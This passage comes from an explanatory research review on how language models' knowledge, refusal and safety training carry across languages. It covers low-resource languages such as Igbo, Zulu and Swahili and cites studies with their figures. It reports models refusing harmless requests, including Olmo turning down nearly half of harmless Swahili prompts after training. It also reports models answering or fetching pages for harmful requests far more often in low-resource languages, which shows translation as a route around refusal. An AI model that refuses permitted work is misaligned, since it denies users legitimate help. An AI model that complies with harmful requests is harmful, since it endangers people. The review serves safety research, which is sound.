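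### How well knowledge crosses languages

The most controlled evidence comes from Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on about 55 billion tokens of Persian, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. They then tested whether the model could pick the correct completion of a sentence from five similar options. Of the facts it got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. A model trained on the full Persian corpus scored 59.7%, and one with no Persian training scored 27.5%. English knowledge alone therefore produced roughly two-fifths of the improvement seen with the full Persian corpus.

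Facts that were common in the English text transferred to Persian more easily. When a fact's subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, the model did little better in Persian than one with no Persian training. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million appearances, it got 46% to 51% right. Specialised knowledge is often rare even in English, so it may be among the last to become available in another language. These results come from one small model, though, and Persian and English use different scripts.

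Larger models transfer more ability between languages, especially when a question depends on reasoning. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and estimated how much of a model's success on a question carries over to the same question in another language, with 100 meaning all of it. It compared models whose training data ended before January 2025 with later ones. The median score rose from 91 to 98 for school mathematics and from 73 to 88 for academic questions, but only from 65 to 75 for obscure facts. The academic questions covered 28 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof. The factual test covered no low-resource languages, so facts may transfer less well to those languages than these scores suggest.

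An older comparison shows how much a model's strength affects its drop in accuracy outside English. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same academic questions in 29 languages. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% in English and 71.9% in Swahili, while Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 71.5% and 35.2%.

Script also affects how well a model can use what it knows. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn tested five models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from. After they accounted for script and for how well each model read the language, sharing a language with the fact made no measurable difference. Names caused some of the loss, since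 giving the models the key name in its original spelling raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others. English knowledge should therefore be easier to use in Zulu or Igbo, which use the Latin alphabet, than in Amharic or Lao, provided the model reads them equally well.

### Understanding usually comes before writing

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, separated understanding from writing by asking two models with 8 billion parameters to translate single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. At each of the later layers, they read off the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Often the right concept appeared in English or another high-resource language, but the model then failed to express it in the target language. For Llama 3.1, this failure caused more than half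 of the errors in 78% of language pairs, and 91% of the errors from Spanish into Marathi.

Aya 23, the other model, had a different problem with input in Telugu, which it does not officially support. The right concept appeared at some layer for 25% of Telugu words, compared with 85% of Spanish ones, so the model failed on most Telugu words before it had to write the answer. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama wrote better, but failures of expression still made up a large share of its errors.

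Single words are much simpler than a page of technical instructions. Still, the results suggest that *U* rises before *W* as the amount of training text in a language grows, and that a model can follow requests in a language for some time before it writes that language well.

### The hump hypothesis

If refusal arrives later than understanding, the rate of harmful answers should rise and then fall as text grows, as it does in the opening section's invented table. Each part of this hump predicts a different combination of results:

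| Text in the language | Understanding | Refusal of harmful requests | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | Poor | Low or erratic | Replies are mostly off-topic or unusable, and harmless tasks fail too |
| More | Good | Well below English | Harmless tasks succeed, and the model answers harmful requests that it would refuse in English |
| Most | Good | Close to English | The model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones |

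The hypothesis would fail if a model refused the Zulu requests it understood about as often as their English versions, because harmful answers would then never rise above the English rate. If refusal never caught up, harmful answers would rise and then level off instead of falling. The point at which they peak should also depend on the request, because a short answer in everyday words requires less skill in a language than a long technical procedure.

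### Translation and tools lower the capability threshold

Writing ability matters only if the answer has to be in the user's language. A model that understands Igbo but writes it badly can reply in English, and the user can run the reply through translation software. In the invented example above, that would raise *W* from 50% to nearly 100% and double *C* to about 60%, without any more training text in the language. Refusal would not improve, so the data gap would widen.

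Tools further reduce the ability a model needs in the user's language. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as fetching web pages or running programs, by issuing commands in a fixed format. The commands look the same whether the user writes in English or Igbo, so the agent has to understand the language but hardly has to write it. The pages it fetches can also supply knowledge it lacks.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested this with ten models and 296 harmful requests. Each request came with the address of a web page that directly assisted the task. The team translated the requests into six languages but kept the page, the system instructions and the tool description in English. Each model decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, read it and wrote an answer. As a control, eight of the models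 received the same addresses with a harmless request to summarise the page. In a separate test without tools, the models had to state in English what each harmful request asked for.

The table compares four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) with four closed models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The amounts of text come from mC4, a public web corpus, because the models' own training data is unknown. The control did not cover Lao or Haitian Creole.

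| Language | Tokens in mC4 | Small: understood | Small: harmful calls | Small: harmless calls | Closed: understood | Closed: harmful calls | Closed: harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,733 billion | 99.2% | 61.7% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 39.1% | 95.5% |
| Chinese | 39 billion | 93.6% | 68.1% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 44.0% | 96.1% |
| Hindi | 24 billion | 82.3% | 83.1% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 43.4% | 94.7% |
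| Swahili | 1 billion | 44.0% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 90.8% | 55.0% | 96.0% |
| Haitian Creole | 0.2 billion | 48.4% | 93.7% | – | 91.8% | 79.5% | – |
| Lao | 0.1 billion | 27.1% | 92.7% | – | 94.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Igbo | 0.09 billion | 10.0% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 95.3% |

Both groups fetched pages for harmful requests more often in languages with less text. Their rate for harmless requests stayed between about 94% and 97%, so the increase was not a general rise in tool use. In English, the small models fetched the page 35.5 percentage points more often for harmless requests than for harmful ones, compared with 1.4 points in Igbo.

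But the small models' results are poor evidence of harmful capability. They understood only a tenth of the Igbo requests, and a model can fetch an address in a message without understanding it. The closed models understood most requests in every language, and Nawal and colleagues also tested them without supplying an address. They counted the requests for which a model chose an address that served the harmful task, which it could hardly do without understanding the request. The rate was 14.8% in English, 46.0% in Igbo, 38.2% in Swahili, 32.4% in Haitian Creole and 31.1% in Lao. These rates are the best evidence in the study that the models' understanding had developed further than their refusal.

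Translation explains part of the increase. When the team translated the Igbo requests back into English, the closed models fetched the supplied page for 50.0% of them, compared with 39.1% of the English originals. This difference is about a third of the increase seen with Igbo, even though the models were reading English, perhaps because two rounds of translation had made the harmful intent less clear. Keeping only the Igbo translations that three AI judges accepted reduced the average increase across all ten models from 27.5 to 23.3 points, so bad translations cannot account for most of it.

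The rate of harmful calls does not always rise sharply in low-resource languages. Two newer open models, Qwen 3.5 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion), understood an average of 79% of requests in the four lowest-resource languages. Their rate of harmful calls rose only from 33.1% in English to 39.9% in those languages.

### What the models did with the page

Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers that followed each fetch, and another model to classify a sample of the non-harmful ones. Their estimates are below. The remaining few per cent in each row were borderline.

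| Models and request language | Harmful | Refused | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| Small, Chinese and Hindi | 58.4% | 26.4% | 14.7% |
| Small, four lowest-resource languages | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Closed, English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| Closed, Chinese and Hindi | 67.2% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| Closed, four lowest-resource languages | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

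The small models gave fewer harmful answers in the lowest-resource languages because more of their answers were unusable, while refusals hardly changed. This fits the low-data side of the hump. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, their harmful rate rose from 67.9% in English to 71.0% on requests they understood in those languages, and fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on requests they did not understand.

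The closed models fit the middle of the hump, where understanding is good and refusal is weak. More surprisingly, their Chinese and Hindi results fit there too. The models understood about 98% of the requests in those languages but refused far less often after reading the page than they did in English. The harmful rate rose even among requests that had led to a fetch in English, so which requests got through does not fully explain the difference. In Chinese, the models fetched pages almost as they did in English but were less likely to refuse once they had read them. The refusal threshold can therefore depend on which decision a test measures.

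The drop in harm at the low-data end disappears when fetching and answering are combined. The share of requests that led to both a fetch and a harmful answer rose from 32.3% in English to 46.7% in Igbo for the small models, and from 17.7% to 55.3% for the closed models. Supplying an address and an English page had removed much of the protection that poor language ability would otherwise give.

Another experiment isolated the effect of writing. The requests were in English, the page was in Igbo or Swahili, and the models had to answer in either English or the page's language. The small models' harmful rate was 78.6% when they answered in English and 65.4% in Igbo or Swahili. For the closed models, the answer language made no clear difference with pages in either language. Letting a model answer in English therefore lowers the capability threshold mainly for models that write the other language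 badly.

### What refusal tests leave out

Most tests record whether a model refused or produced something harmful, but few check whether a harmful answer would be useful. Nawal and colleagues came closer than most by examining the non-harmful answers. When the small models had to write in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of their non-harmful answers were real refusals. In 79.2%, the model cited the language as the problem or failed to produce a usable answer.

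The harmful answers received no comparable check. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 counted as harmful, although GPT-4o could give a 3 to a reply that offered related content without precautions. The web page already contained the harmful material, so an answer that only repeated it gave little to anyone who could open and translate the page. Eighty of the 296 requests were for copyrighted text, which is a different kind of harm from instructions for a weapon. No native speakers checked the labels in the four lowest-resource languages. In those languages, a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 73% to 86% of answers and labelled fewer of them harmful.

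Someone who knows both the subject and the language would have to judge whether an answer is useful, meaning correct, complete and better than an ordinary web search. Harmless technical tasks of similar difficulty could substitute, since they require the same understanding, knowledge and writing but give the model no reason to refuse. Without such tests, a high rate of harmful answers in a language shows only that refusal is weak in that language. The model might need much more training text in the language before its answers could enable serious harm.

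## How far refusal carries over from safety training in other languages

A model that can follow a harmful request in Zulu may not have been trained on any refusals in Zulu. Whether it refuses anyway depends on cross-lingual transfer, the effect of training in one language on behaviour in another. In early 2024 the evidence suggested that safety training did little to make models refuse in low-resource languages, even when the safety data included those languages. Experiments from 2026 mostly found that refusal carries over to languages with no safety data, though less reliably to Zulu and Hausa than to Welsh.

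### How developers teach refusal

Training on example replies, the first stage of safety training, is called supervised fine-tuning. A base model, one that has had only pretraining, learns to predict each reply token by token. Preference training instead uses two replies to each prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score replies, by minimising this loss:

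```
loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies score equally and 0.13 when the better one scores 2 points higher. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model is a weak point in low-resource languages because it needs enough ability in a language to distinguish good replies from bad ones.

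Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities:

```
r(reply) = β × log( p_now(reply) / p_start(reply) )
```

Here *p_start* is the probability the model assigned to the reply before this training, and β is a constant the developer chooses. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes a refusal 100 times as likely and the harmful answer one hundredth as likely. The scores become 0.46 and −0.46, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34.

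With either method, the safety data can be in English only, in several large languages, or in a mix with equal numbers of examples in each language. The non-English examples are usually machine translations, and their quality matters as well as their number. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

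### A gap that opened with safety training

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) safety-trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 in ten languages at once. They used a public collection of English conversations with preferred and rejected replies, and machine-translated it into four more high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, whose safety data Meta has not described in detail. The table gives the share of on-topic replies that were harmful.

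| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| The same, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Pretraining had left Llama 2 about equally willing to do harm in both tiers. The gap appeared because safety training lowered the harmful rate less in low-resource languages: by 10 points against 20 for supervised fine-tuning, by 2 against 11 once RLHF followed, and by 23 against 42 in Meta's version. (The paper prints the high-resource reductions as 3 points larger than its own before and after rates imply.)

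The translated safety data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of examples in Hausa or Igbo cannot explain the gap between high- and low-resource languages. Fine-tuning on a single high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, while fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help in any. RLHF made the fine-tuned model worse, perhaps because the reward model was inaccurate. It picked the better reply 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing.

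Shen and colleagues concluded that Llama 2's pretraining included too little text in these languages for safety training to work. To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than with Llama 2 in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. This only weakly supports their conclusion, although the extra pretraining may have been too small to matter.

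The harmful rate also leaves out off-topic replies. Llama 2's chat version stayed on topic for 91% of prompts in high-resource languages and 37% in low-resource ones. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average on-topic rate suggests that roughly 32% of all replies were harmful in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. By this estimate, Llama 2 produced fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo even though it refused less reliably there, as the hump hypothesis predicts for languages with very little text.

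### English only, large languages or a balanced mix

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, varied the mix of languages in the safety data. They built RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred reply and a harmful answer as the rejected one. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusal by removing a direction in the model's internal activations. They trained these models with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 2,889 examples per language and measured how often the models answered new prompts of the same kinds unsafely.

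The larger languages in the table are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues call these six low-resource, but each has far more web text than Swahili.

| Safety data | Examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
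|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal disabled) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Balanced, all 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

At 70 billion parameters, the balanced mix was clearly best. The unsafe rate in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after balanced training. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the balanced mix as best at both sizes, but in their figures for the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave the worst result in the smaller languages, and English alone did better with a twelfth of the data. Because the number of examples grows with the number of languages, the 70B results don't show how much of the improvement came from more languages and how much from more training.

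A second experiment held the amount of safety data fixed and trained the 8B model on one language at a time. English was the best single language overall. In four of the six smaller languages, it even led to a lower unsafe rate than training on the target language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. A model trained on Latvian still gave unsafe answers to 35% of English prompts. Transfer was stronger between related languages such as Polish and Czech.

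As a side effect, English-only training made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the language of the prompt. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still withholds the harmful answer, but someone who reads only Slovak won't understand it.

These results probably overstate how easily refusal spreads. Meta's safety training had already taught the starting models to refuse, so DPO may have revived that behaviour instead of teaching it from scratch. The training data also contained only harmful prompts, so a model could have done well by learning to refuse almost anything. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general knowledge, which hardly changed, and fluency, but neither test is designed to detect over-refusal.

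In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues found training on high-resource data alone less dependable. They trained three models on 802 harmful English prompts paired with refusals, either alone or together with translations into other languages. Their method updates only the parameters they had linked to refusal in English, which make up under 0.6% of a model's total. The rates below are averages over several languages, on MultiJail and on a translated version of AdvBench.

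| Model | Test | Before | English data only | With translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | AdvBench | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

Safety training on English data alone made Llama much safer, did little for Qwen and raised Gemma's unsafe rate from 8% to 43%. Training on refusals should not cause such a rise, so the Gemma run may have damaged the model in some way, which would make it weak evidence about transfer. Adding translations helped in every case.

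### Languages with no safety data of their own

A balanced mix cannot include every language, so for most languages the useful test is whether safety training in many languages makes a model safer in one it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues removed one language at a time from Llama's training data and tested the model in that language. In Bengali, the unsafe rate fell from roughly 70% to 13% on AdvBench and 15% on MultiJail. The starting figure is approximate because their tables are inconsistent about which baseline belongs to which test.

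Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, ran the same kind of test on Gemma 2 with a related method. The unsafe rate on MultiJail, averaged over five languages left out of the safety training, fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali had the highest final rate, at 7.3%.

Both teams used specialised methods that few developers would choose. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare their own technique with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They trained Qwen3 8B on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested it on MultiJail.

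| Language | In the safety data? | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Korean | No | 13.3% | 5.7% | 10.5% |
| Thai | No | 9.5% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Javanese | No | 19.7% | 35.9% | 23.2% |
| Swahili | No | 94.9% | 96.2% | 94.9% |

Refusal spread to Korean and Thai, which have plenty of text, but not to Swahili or Javanese. On a second test, ordinary training in four other languages improved Javanese slightly but left Swahili at 97% to 98%. The Swahili rate is strangely high, nearly five times the Javanese rate, and may partly reflect how the judge model scored confused replies.

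### Safety training in 44 languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran the largest experiment, in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They turned 2,000 harmful English prompts into templates, translated the templates into 43 other languages, and filled each one with either harmful or harmless terms. This produced pairs of near-identical prompts in which the model should refuse only the harmful one. The full training set had about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 answers to harmless requests from the same pipeline, and 1.85 million general instruction examples to preserve other abilities.

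They used it on models that already had safety training, including Apertus 8B (a Swiss model built to cover many languages), Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO on its own replies. The unsafe and over-refusal rates below are averages over 60 languages, on prompts built from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests not used in training. The last column shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics in English.

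| Model and stage | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| Apertus, fine-tuned and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Olmo, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| Olmo, fine-tuned | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| Olmo, fine-tuned and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
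| Llama, fine-tuned | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| Llama, fine-tuned and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

Unsafe answers became rare in all three models. DPO reversed most of the rise in over-refusal for Apertus and Llama but much less of it for Olmo. None of the models recovered its mathematics score, which fell by 7 to 16 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data caused part of this loss, in which case it is not due to safety training alone.

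The over-refusal rates are probably overestimates. Human experts agreed with the label for only 65% of the prompts labeled harmless, so some of the refusals were reasonable. Most of the additional over-refusals after fine-tuning were also partial or hedged answers, and few were outright refusals.

Sixteen of the 60 test languages had no safety data in this training. They improved nearly as much as the others.

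| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Many of the held-out languages have a close relative in the training data, such as Croatian for Bosnian and Portuguese for Galician, which makes transfer easier. The African languages are a harder test, and their individual results vary more. Each cell gives the unsafe rate before and after both stages of training.

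| Language | In the safety data? | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |
| Welsh | No | 9.3% → 1.3% | 4.1% → 2.6% | 10.7% → 1.7% |

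Apertus ended at about 1% in the three African languages with safety data and at 7% and 10% in the two without. Those two, Hausa and Zulu, account for most of the difference between its averages for languages with and without safety data. Excluding them would lower the average for languages without safety data to 1.4%. The lack of safety data therefore had little effect on Apertus in Welsh but a large one in Zulu.

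In Amharic, however, Olmo's unsafe answers rose fourfold, even though the new training included Amharic safety data. Before that training, Olmo had low rates of unsafe answers in several languages that it probably handles badly, including Amharic, Georgian and Welsh, and rates above 30% in Korean, Thai and Polish. Its Amharic replies may have been too confused to do harm until the new training, which was mostly general instruction data, taught it to stay on topic. Neuwinger and colleagues do not test this explanation.

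### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

Shen and colleagues found that Hausa safety data had almost no benefit in Hausa, while Neuwinger and colleagues cut unsafe Hausa answers by 38% to 69% without any Hausa safety data. The amount of safety data explains this difference poorly. Krasnodębska and colleagues needed only 2,889 English examples to reduce Llama 8B's unsafe answers to 3% in the smaller European languages. For Llama and Olmo, Neuwinger and colleagues used a sample of 400,000 examples, with roughly 840 refusals per language if the refusals were spread evenly.

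Cleaner data is a more plausible explanation. Every preferred reply in RefusEU is a refusal, and a manual check of 1,200 of them found no errors. In the 2024 data, the preferred reply was only the better of two, and not necessarily a refusal. Shen and colleagues also used a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model for languages as small as Kamba, and acknowledged that its mistakes added noise.

Base models have also improved. A reward model guesses at random in low-resource languages, which suggests that Llama 2 could barely read them. Llama 3.1 is much better at Basque, for example, even before any extra training. A stronger model can recognise that a Hausa request means the same as an English one it has learned to refuse. But general strength is not enough, and how well the model knows the particular language seems to be what matters. After English-only training, the 70B Llama was less safe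 than the 8B one in the smaller European languages, and Qwen3, released in 2025, gained nothing in Swahili from training in other languages.

Part of the 2026 improvement comes from tests that resemble the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues tested on prompts from a separate source, but the same pipeline had translated and filled in both the training and test prompts. They also tested on MultiJail, whose prompts did not come from that pipeline. Llama's unsafe rate in low-resource languages still fell there, from 4.3% to 1.7% after both stages. For Apertus, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate in low-resource languages from 3.6% to 2.6% but raised it in the higher tiers, and the average over nine languages rose from 2.1% to 2.3%. Miao and colleagues found an even clearer case in Swahili, where ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama's unsafe rate on AdvBench from 48.6% to 17.3%, but on MultiJail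 it rose from 37.8% to 39.4%.

Neuwinger and colleagues also ran MultiJail on a Llama model after RefusEU training. Its unsafe rate was 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, although RefusEU covers only European languages. Without the model's refusal rate on harmless requests in those three languages, this result could reflect either near-perfect transfer or a model that refuses nearly everything.

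Unsafe rates are not safely comparable across studies because the studies measure them differently. Miao and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 49.5% in Bengali and 37.8% in Swahili for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail. Neuwinger and colleagues used a different judge model and found an average of 4.3% for the same model across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Changes within a single study are more reliable evidence. They suggest that better base models and cleaner refusals are the most likely causes of the gains, and that the training data's resemblance to the tests inflates them. Training Llama 2 and a current model on the same safety data would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody appears to have done this.

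### What this means for the refusal threshold

The opening example put the refusal threshold where a model's refusal rate comes within five points of its English rate. Neuwinger and colleagues report the rate of unsafe answers rather than refusals, but applying the same margin gives a rough idea of which languages have reached the threshold. After both stages of training, Apertus's unsafe-answer rate was within five points of its English rate in 57 of the 59 other languages, Llama's in 58 and Olmo's in 54. The exceptions were Zulu and Hausa for Apertus, Zulu for Llama, and Hausa, Amharic, Hindi, Nepali and Maltese for Olmo.

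With broad multilingual safety training, the refusal threshold for current models seems to be below the amount of text that most of these 59 languages have. It may be above the amount that Zulu and Hausa have, at least when the safety data excludes them. The threshold is probably higher when all the safety data is in English, as the Slovenian result for the 70B Llama suggests. None of these studies reports how much pretraining text was in each language, so the thresholds cannot be given in tokens.

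The amount of target-language safety data needed also depends on the language. Welsh and Galician needed none. For Yoruba and Swahili, Apertus had about 4,700 refusals per language, if they were spread evenly, and reached the same low rate as in European languages. None of these studies varied the number of target-language examples, so a few hundred might have worked as well. Either number is tiny compared with the millions of tokens of pretraining text that separate Zulu from Swahili, so lowering the refusal threshold takes far less data with safety examples than with pretraining text. Safety examples work only if the model can read the language, which Llama 2 could not do in 2024 and Olmo perhaps could not do in Amharic.

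Both results fit weak comprehension better than strict mismatched generalization, which would predict little refusal in any language without safety data. They also don't rule out a data gap. Refusal seems to transfer last to the languages a model knows least, and the model may already understand many harmful requests in those languages.

### The cost to users in each language

A low unsafe rate is worth less if safety training makes the model less helpful to the same users. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured that loss by language. They define the Safety Cost in a language *L* as the probability that a judge finds the reply of the model without safety training more helpful than the reply of the safety-trained model:

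```
Cost(L) = P(reply without safety training preferred | L)
Marginal cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)
```

If the judge prefers the reply from the version without safety training for 58 of 100 prompts in English and 65 of 100 in Thai, the measured loss from safety training is 7 percentage points larger in Thai. Comparing two versions of one model in the same language cancels out most of its general weakness in that language. Comparing Thai answers with English ones would mix that weakness with the effect of safety training.

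Yoon and colleagues needed harmless prompts that were sensitive enough to trigger refusals, so they took 100 from each of three over-refusal tests and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, each alongside a copy with the refusal direction removed. They used GPT-5-mini to judge the replies, and its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese.

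Safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, with a smaller difference for Llama 3.3. In many languages, it also reduced harmful answers less than in English, a combination Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. In Chinese, it reduced harmful answers about as much as in English but still reduced helpfulness more in most of the models.

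Over-refusal accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest of the three tests. On the other two, the safety-trained model and its copy refused about equally often, yet the judge still preferred the copy's answers more often outside English. Those answers were mainly more practical and complete. A test that counts only refusals would not detect this loss.

Qwen3 had the opposite pattern, losing less helpfulness in several languages than in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to refusal not activating. If safety training barely changes how a model answers in Thai, it cannot make those answers much less helpful or much safer. A small loss of helpfulness is therefore a good result only if the unsafe rate is also low.

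They checked this by comparing two models, without removing refusal from either. Both were trained from the base version of Qwen3 8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One was then trained on 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The table compares their Safety Cost with that of the released Qwen3 32B.

| Language | 8B pair, English-only safety data | Released 32B model |
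|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

The drawbacks of English-only safety data appeared mostly in English. In the released model, they were about as large in Chinese as in English, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that Alibaba, the Chinese company that developed it, had included much more Chinese safety training. The 8B pair is therefore indirect evidence that English safety examples change a model's behaviour less in other languages, even ones with plenty of text. None of the languages tested falls below the 0.1% cut-off, so the drawbacks in Zulu or Hausa are unknown.

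Extra training made Olmo refuse harmful requests in Swahili about as reliably as in English, but it also made the model refuse nearly half of harmless Swahili requests. Before the training, Olmo refused 10.3% of harmless requests in English and 2.7% in other languages, and it gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of harmful requests in English and 21.5% overall. After the training, the unsafe rate in Swahili had dropped to 1.0%, while refusals of harmless requests had risen from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and barely changed in English, at 10.1%.

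## Why a model can register harm and still answer

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm and still not refused. The reply can look the same in both cases, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes as it processes the request to tell them apart. A model that already registers harm in Swahili might need only a small correction, while one that doesn't might need more training on Swahili text.

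### Measuring harmfulness inside a model

A language model processes text through layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5 7B. For each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation (3,584 numbers in this model). These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and requests with similar content tend to have points near each other.

To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and average the activations of each group at one layer. The direction points from the harmless average to the harmful one:

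```
v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖
score(x) = h(x) · v
```

The two μ terms are the averages, and dividing by the distance between them makes *v* one unit long. The harmfulness score of a request *x* is how far its activation *h(x)* lies along *v*, calculated by multiplying the matching coordinates of *h(x)* and *v* and adding the results.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the English averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful request scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and the average harmless one scores 0.2. Suppose also that individual requests score within one point of their group's average, and that the model refuses any request scoring above a cut-off of 2.7, halfway between the two English average scores. The table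 adds two invented low-resource languages.

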